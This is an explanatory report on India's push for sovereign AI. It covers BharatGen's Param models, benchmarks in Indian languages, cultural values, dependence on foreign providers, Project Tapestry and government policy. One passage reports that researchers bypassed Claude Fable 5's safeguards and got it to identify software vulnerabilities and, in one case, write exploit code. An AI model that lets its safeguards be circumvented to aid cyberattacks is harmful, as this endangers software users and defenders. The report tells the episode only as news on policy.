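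*IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 11 languages with less text online, using 13,207 questions from university-level language and literature exams. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 58% and GPT-5 averaged 45%, but GPT-5 scored only 31.6% in Bodo. These results support the complaint that global models serve small languages badly, at least as of 2025.

Gemini's exam scores also suggest that a foreign model can do fairly well in a language with little public text. FineWeb2, a large public collection of web text, has 0.6 million words of Dogri and 1,643 million of Nepali, yet Gemini scored 54% in Dogri and 52% in Nepali. The exams differ between languages, and Google may have private data, so the scores are only weak evidence that related languages helped.

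The team's ties to BharatGen are less worrying because BharatGen's models did not rank first in ParamBench and none of the 20 models tested in IndicParam came from BharatGen. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, say IndicParam also covers Param2 and Sarvam-30B, but the 2025 IndicParam paper predates both models.

In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain, who work at the government agency behind India's Aadhaar identity system, compared published results. They gave Indian-language testing two points out of six for maturity. Both points were for the number of Indian models reporting scores, and it got none for common standards or independent checking. Sarvam, Krutrim (another Indian developer) and BharatGen mostly report different tests, so nobody can rank their models from the published scores. Agarwal and Jain believe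 that the Sanskriti test used for Param2 is not the academic test of the same name used for Param-1, although they cite the same paper for both.

The best foreign models now do very well in Hindi. *Hindi Language*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists scores of 94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 92 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 91 for GPT-5, and newer models have since replaced all three. BharatGen's page does not compare Param2 with any of them. An older result gives some idea of the gap. In *MILU*, GPT-4o averaged 74% across 11 languages, while Param-1 got 30% in Hindi. Param-1 is far smaller, and a fairer comparison would be with a model that runs on the same hardware.

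OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* reports that the company's models still have substantial room for improvement on IndQA, its own test of Indian languages and culture. Low scores are partly by design, because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages* explains.

Foreign companies can also hire Indian expertise. Anthropic is building tests for agriculture and law with Karya, an Indian company that also collects language data for domestic AI projects. The claim that global models serve Indian languages poorly is out of date for Hindi. The claim is stronger for languages such as Bodo, but BharatGen has not yet shown that its models do better in them.

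### Does training in India give a model Indian values?

In Shaastra's July 2026 article, the reporter writes that models trained on Western text carry assumptions about rationality, individual agency and social relationships. The reporter then quotes Ramakrishnan, who says sovereign AI should "reflect India's own philosophical traditions and social realities" instead of translating someone else's. IIT Madras, which publishes the magazine, belongs to the BharatGen consortium.

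Such an assumption might appear when a student asks whether to take a job far from home against her parents' wishes. Even in flawless Hindi, an answer that treats the decision as hers alone favors one view of how much say parents should have.

There is good evidence that models lean this way. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) tested six models made for India and six global ones on the World Values Survey, on 94 opinion questions where Indians and Americans differ, and on questions about customs and etiquette. The Indian models matched Indian answers no better than the global models did, and the average American respondent was closer to Indian values than any Indian model was. The team also asked 115 Indians to write short pieces, such as an essay on a favourite festival, with AI suggestions. Suggestions from both kinds of model made the writing more Western or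 more exotic.

At least some of the Indian models were fine-tuned versions of global ones, and fine-tuning sometimes weakened the match with Indian culture. ParamBench shows something similar for knowledge, with Sarvam-M scoring below Mistral's own version of the model in 16 of the 21 subjects, including history, philosophy and Indian culture. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of culturally grounded data, especially for pre-training. This supports Ramakrishnan's case for training from scratch, but they tested no BharatGen model, so it doesn't show that his approach works.

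Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning strongly affects a model's values. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as abortion through the later stages of training. Fine-tuning on example conversations set the stances, and further training on people's preferences barely changed them. If that holds generally, a developer could give a foreign model more Indian values by fine-tuning it on the right conversations. The Indian models in *Fluent but Foreign* may have failed because their fine-tuning examples covered languages and tasks but not values.

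BharatGen has a problem whether pre-training or fine-tuning sets a model's values. Building from scratch let it choose its own data, but most of the text it chose is also used by other developers. In pre-training, half of Param2's text was English, and much of Param-1's English came from the same public web collections that Western developers use. Some of Param-1's Hindi was translated, although Ramakrishnan objects to translation. In fine-tuning, Param-1's examples included 207,000 from Tülu 3, an American collection, in addition to those generated by DeepSeek's model.

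Knowing about Indian culture is also different from sharing its values. BharatGen asked Param-1 and four rival models to complete a sentence about what Diwali symbolises. All five wrote about the triumph of good over evil, and Param-1 then switched to Holi. Such an answer is weak evidence of how a model would advise the student. BharatGen could learn more by giving Param2 the same 94 opinion questions.

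### Whose India?

Developers also have to decide which traditions and whose social realities their models should reflect. Param-1's fine-tuning data included entries from DharmaWiki on Sanatana Dharma, or the Hindu tradition. The main list of sources in the Param-1 paper includes nothing comparable for Islam, Christianity, Sikhism or tribal religions, though India has some 200 million Muslims. BharatGen also had to decide which material was too religiously sensitive to keep. Panini's grammar also comes from the Sanskrit tradition, though linguists have good technical reasons to use it.

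People want to change some social realities. Karya asks women to complete sentences such as "because I'm a woman, I cannot do", then tests its data for the biases they describe. Its co-founder, Manu Chopra, doesn't want models to repeat those biases. A model that matched the average Indian survey answer would reproduce some of them and often side with the majority against minorities. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge a related criticism of their method, that national averages treat a country as culturally uniform.

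Hindi made up about 40% of the text labelled as Indian-language in the first phase of Param2's training, and around 44% of Indians gave it as their mother tongue in the 2011 census. This weakens the charge that BharatGen favours Hindi, although the census counts Bhojpuri and Rajasthani as Hindi. The other 21 languages shared 1.5 trillion tokens, and BharatGen does not say how it divided them. If the split resembled FineWeb2's, Bodo and Santali got very little.

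Ramakrishnan wants to use the gradual shift from one dialect to the next as a source of training data, and he has asked anyone with Indian-language texts to share them. NDTV's reporter goes further and says BharatGen's system respects dialectal variation. The best example is a speaking coach that BharatGen trained on dialects from Maharashtra so that it would not mark students down for speaking English with strong regional accents. Shaastra gives no accuracy figures for the coach.

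AI tools still have gaps in Ho, a language of Jharkhand. Shaastra's reporter describes asking a model for a recipe for *hari ba subzi*, a dish made from amaltas flowers. The model mistook the name for *hari bhari subzi* and explained how to stir-fry vegetables. Chameli, a Ho community worker, could not find a tool to translate *gein*, a mushroom people gather in the forest. Ho also has different words for "we" depending on whether the listener is included. Tamil and Marathi make the same distinction, so joint training might help with the grammar, but training on those languages would not teach a model what *gein* means.

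Param2 covers Santali, which India's constitution recognises, but not Ho. Chameli says young people are already moving from Ho to Hindi and Santali because those are easier to use online, and a national model that works well in both would give them another reason to switch.

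## Dependence on foreign AI companies and India's policy debate

Ramakrishnan bases his argument for independence on the claim that India cannot become a developed country without deploying AI. The best models come from foreign companies, which can withdraw them by choice or on their governments' orders. He concludes that India has to make AI itself, telling The Federal, "Instead of just being consumers, Indians must become producers of technology."

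Ramakrishnan's first claim is about using AI, and most countries use AI they did not make. The case for building it in India therefore rests on the risk that the country could lose access to foreign systems. Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (March 2026) credits Ramakrishnan with a passage stating that BharatGen's model aimed to reduce India's dependence on foreign AI systems. Three months later, the US government's actions showed how that dependence could be harmful.

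### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released its newest model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations that defend software.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent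 it. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic, which had a stake in the result, found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

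On 26 June the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

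*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also had to agree to cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so the risk is not confined to one company.

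Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". In India, developers and think tanks called for independent AI infrastructure. In *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* (2026), the columnist Rajeev Srinivasan later argued that India need not build the best model, but must be a country that "cannot be switched off".

The episode shows that a foreign government can cut Indians off from a leading model overnight, even when it has no quarrel with India, but it is much weaker evidence about the remedy. An Indian company that lost Fable 5 could switch to an older Claude model the same evening, or keep using any open-weight model on its own server. Param2 would have been a poor replacement. It has 17 billion parameters, and BharatGen itself warns that the model is not ready for real services. A small Indian model might one day be good enough to summarise circulars, but it would not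 have helped a company that used Fable 5 for difficult programming.

Indian-built models make more sense as insurance against a longer and wider cut-off, especially if companies also stopped releasing open weights, as Ganesan thinks they may.

### Chips and foreign partners

In September 2025 the news agency ANI reported that Ramakrishnan said BharatGen was building a "fully indigenous" set of AI technologies (*BharatGen building indigenous AI stack rooted in Indian language and culture*, Lokmat Times, 2025). The chips, at least, are foreign, since BharatGen's allocation consists of Nvidia H100s. Sarvam also trained its models on 4,096 H100s.

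Ramakrishnan and Bal acknowledge that access to GPUs is crucial. In *India's AI will look quite interesting, says BharatGen executives* (Shinde, 2025), they said BharatGen works with Nvidia for training in Indian data centres and was talking to Qualcomm and Intel about inference. More suppliers would help if Nvidia raised its prices or ran short of stock. But all three companies are American, so a single US export order could cover them all.

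Such an order would take longer to cause harm than the one in June. Chips already in India would keep running, and BharatGen could finish the model it was training. The order would hurt BharatGen when it needed more chips to serve more users or newer ones to keep up.

When The Federal asked whether India was up to speed in data centres and semiconductors, Ramakrishnan pointed to the government's semiconductor and supercomputing programmes and to an announcement involving the Indian engineering company L&T and Nvidia. He also said the logs from BharatGen's training runs could help engineers design better hardware. This could eventually help Indian chip designers, but it does not give BharatGen another source of chips now.

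IBM, Ramakrishnan's former employer, is another foreign partner. He told Analytics India Magazine that "we are not collaborating with IBM on foundational models" and that partners could add value on top of BharatGen's own technology. Much of the agreement fits that description, including demonstrations on IBM's business software. However, IBM (2025) also announced work on preparing data, a framework for governing model development, and research into new model architectures. This work is closer to building foundation models than Ramakrishnan implied, and he says India must control both data and architecture. The dependence still looks mild, because the data tools are open source and BharatGen could keep using them without IBM.

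### Project Tapestry

Ramakrishnan replies more broadly that sovereignty does not require isolation. "The goal is not to wall off India's AI from the world," he told Shaastra. He wants India to bring its own data, models and values to shared projects and to keep what it builds. His example is Project Tapestry, through which several countries hope to train a model that none could build alone. BharatGen agreed in June 2026 to lead India's part.

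The organiser is the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes one shared base model and a "node" for each partner, with its own data and computers. Training goes in rounds:

1. Each node receives a copy of the base model.
2. It trains the copy on local data, which changes the copy's parameters.
3. It sends back the new parameters but not the data.
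4. The core merges the nodes' parameters into an improved base model and sends that out.

The simplest way to merge is to average. If one node moves a parameter from 1.0 to 1.2 and another moves it to 1.4, the merged value is 1.3. Each partner can also train a version of the base model that it owns and controls.

By September 2026, BharatGen, Monash University in Australia and two other sites had tested the method. Halving the number of merges while keeping total training constant made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more GPUs and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. A better-equipped partner may therefore gain little from a less-equipped one unless the project finds a better schedule.

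When a site disconnected from the network, its partner continued with the last update it had received. This feature matters most for independence because India would keep the latest base model and its own versions if it lost its connection to the project, though it would miss later improvements.

Keeping the data at home does not guarantee that it stays secret, because a model can memorise parts of its training text and its parameters would then carry them abroad. In AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, Dean Wampler of IBM called preventing this one of the hard parts. The organiser is also a non-profit under American law, chaired by an IBM executive, so a US order might be able to stop it from sending India an updated model.

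In one study relevant to Ramakrishnan's cultural hopes for Indian models, further pre-training on culturally grounded text changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behavior in open-ended use. An Indian model could therefore match Indian survey answers and still give a student the same advice as an American model would.

The AI Alliance plans a small base model by the end of 2026. It will attempt a frontier model, meaning one that rivals the world's best, in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if it has enough chips, data and money.

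### The trillion-parameter target

BharatGen's models are far from that frontier. Ramakrishnan told The Federal that being late has advantages because "we learn from others and avoid traps". BharatGen can learn from methods that other developers publish, but less easily from those they keep secret, and the leaders keep improving while it catches up.

Ramakrishnan told Shinde that BharatGen would go from a few million parameters to "certainly a trillion". It would build small models first, so that the team could learn how to build bigger ones, and then distil the largest into small models. He calls the trillion-parameter target a mandate of the IndiaAI Mission, but Bal has described it as BharatGen's own choice, a goal "we picked" to test what India could build.

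Bal was less enthusiastic about size when Param2 came out. He told Padmanabhan that most business and government uses do not need a trillion-parameter model, which he compared to "a thousand PhDs all bottled into one", and that most organisations want expertise in their own field.

The two men's views are compatible if the giant model is used mainly to train smaller ones. An Indian-built model for that purpose would be worth the expense only if it contained more knowledge of India than the foreign open-weight models that could do the same job, or if its users needed to know where its training data came from.

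A trillion-parameter model would be about 59 times the size of Param2. Param2 was still BharatGen's largest model in November 2026, although Bal had promised "progressively larger models" that year.

A rough calculation suggests that BharatGen has enough chips for the final training run. The computing needed to train a model grows with its active parameters multiplied by its training tokens. If the trillion-parameter model used the same share of its parameters for each token as Param2 and trained on the same amount of text, it would need 59 times as much computing as Param2. Param2's page implies that its training took about 295,000 GPU-hours, so the larger model would take roughly 17 million. BharatGen's full allocation of about 13,640 GPUs could do that in less than eight weeks.

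Trial runs and failures could multiply this figure. Bal told Padmanabhan that BharatGen had used roughly 4,000 GPUs for more than a month, all for training Param2. That is nearly 3 million GPU-hours, about ten times what Param2's page implies. With the same overhead, the larger project would occupy every GPU for around 17 months, longer than the 12 months BharatGen's award covers. Skilled people may be scarcer than GPUs, however. Bal told Analytics India Magazine that BharatGen first needed to find the talent.

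Sarvam may get there sooner. It has already launched a model with 105 billion parameters and plans a trillion-parameter one for coding, cybersecurity and the study of biological molecules. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that small models cannot do this work. If so, Bal is right about most uses but wrong about some that matter a great deal to a government.

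### Should India build models or use them?

Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys and architect of the Aadhaar identity system, is the best-known advocate of concentrating on applications. He has championed India as the world's AI "use-case capital", as Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) noted three days after the American order. In November 2026 Business Standard reported his view that voice is the only practical interface for bringing digital equality to India. This view concerns how people should access AI, so it doesn't indicate that he has changed his mind about who should train it.

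Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, takes nearly the opposite view. He warned in November that India could become a "digital colony" that exports data and imports intelligence, as it once exported cotton and imported cloth. The comparison is flawed because exported cotton was gone, whereas India can still train models on data that foreign companies have copied. However, no one in India may have collected that data, and Raghavan's point about paying for the finished product still stands.

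Sarvam's new Token Factory service sells access to both its own models and foreign ones, running on GPUs in India. Critics asked whether a company with government-subsidised chips should build a business around foreign models, some of them Chinese. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan consider the question legitimate but blame government policy more than Sarvam. They argue that India is backing a few champions instead of creating an industry.

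They cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals for subsidised computing, up to October 2026. Foundation-model builders received 83% of the money. Researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%, with some researchers getting just Rs 18. Some of the builders' share also supports researchers, because BharatGen is a consortium of academic institutions. Still, these figures fit poorly with Ramakrishnan's aim of creating a broad ecosystem, since someone outside the chosen projects has little chance to try a different approach.

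Other positions fall between Nilekani's and Raghavan's. In a 2026 white paper, Jain and Thakur, of the Principal Scientific Adviser's office, call Indian foundation models a "strategic priority". They emphasize small models for fields such as farming and health, with large models as their base. This is close to Ramakrishnan's plan, though the paper sets no trillion-parameter goal and is not formal policy.

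The editor of Shaastra is more doubtful that India can compete at the frontier. *Made-for-India AI* (2026) argues that India lacks the ecosystem to do so and has been trying to lead in applications, but that after the American order it needs a few critical parts of its own. Manabendra Saharia, who is developing a model for satellite data at IIT Delhi, rejects the choice between competing at the frontier and merely fine-tuning foreign models. He built a 300-million-parameter prototype with Nvidia. In a specialised field, this seems a cheaper way for India to start producing its own models.

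Maya Sherman, an AI policy researcher and former Israeli innovation attaché in India, defines sovereignty more strictly than Ramakrishnan does, as running the whole AI chain without depending on anyone. In Shaastra's *No country is fully sovereign in AI* (2026), she says that no country meets this definition and that countries manage their dependencies instead. Ramakrishnan's shorter list of what India must control is one way to do that, but it leaves out chips, perhaps the hardest dependency to manage.

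### Government plans without a definition

The IndiaAI Mission has spread its support across 12 developers, which it chose from 506 proposals. They are building 20 models between them. Their releases include:

| Developer | Model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | Sarvam-105B | Text in Indian languages |
| BharatGen | Param2 | Text in 22 Indian languages and English |
| Tech Mahindra | Project Indus | Education, mainly in Hindi |
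| Fractal | Vaidya 2.0 | Medical diagnosis and science |
| Gnani | Inya VoiceOS | Spoken conversation in more than 15 languages |
| Soket | EKA-1 | General foundation model |
| ZenteiQ | Dhir 2B and 5B | Foundation models |

The government may soon steer critical sectors such as defence and aerospace towards domestic AI models. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) quotes unnamed officials on the plan, which could include asking critical central and state departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely. Officials have also asked defence bodies to review how they could use models from the mission.

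One official said some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading ones, but did not say which models or how this was measured. A model can score 80% as high as a rival on an exam and still fail at most of the hard tasks the rival can do. A department that gave up foreign frontier models would also permanently accept the kind of loss that the American order imposed for 18 days. That may be worth it for secret military work, since sending the data abroad is itself a risk.

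Ramakrishnan has long argued that defence needs systems under Indian control, so the plan brings policy closer to his position. But it classifies models by the nationality of the company, while he judges them by how much the user knows about them. An Indian model with secret training data would therefore satisfy the officials without meeting his standard.

Participants at a Delhi roundtable in December 2026, organised by the Chintan Research Foundation and the law firm Ikigai Law, also wanted to look beyond nationality. According to IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (2026), they treated sovereignty as a spectrum and preferred to ask whether India can operate, audit, maintain and, if necessary, replace a system. They pointed out that India would still depend on imported GPUs even if it hosted a model domestically. Ramakrishnan also treats sovereignty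 as a matter of degree, but the participants' approach would let India buy a foreign service for many purposes if the contract included audit rights and a way to switch providers.

An analysis of 55 Indian central-government documents found no definition of AI sovereignty and no criteria for assessing it. In March 2026 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology pointed departments with sensitive work to "sovereign cloud providers", but did not specify what makes a provider sovereign. An official choosing between Param2 and a foreign open-weight model on the same Indian server would have no agreed standard for deciding which is sovereign enough.
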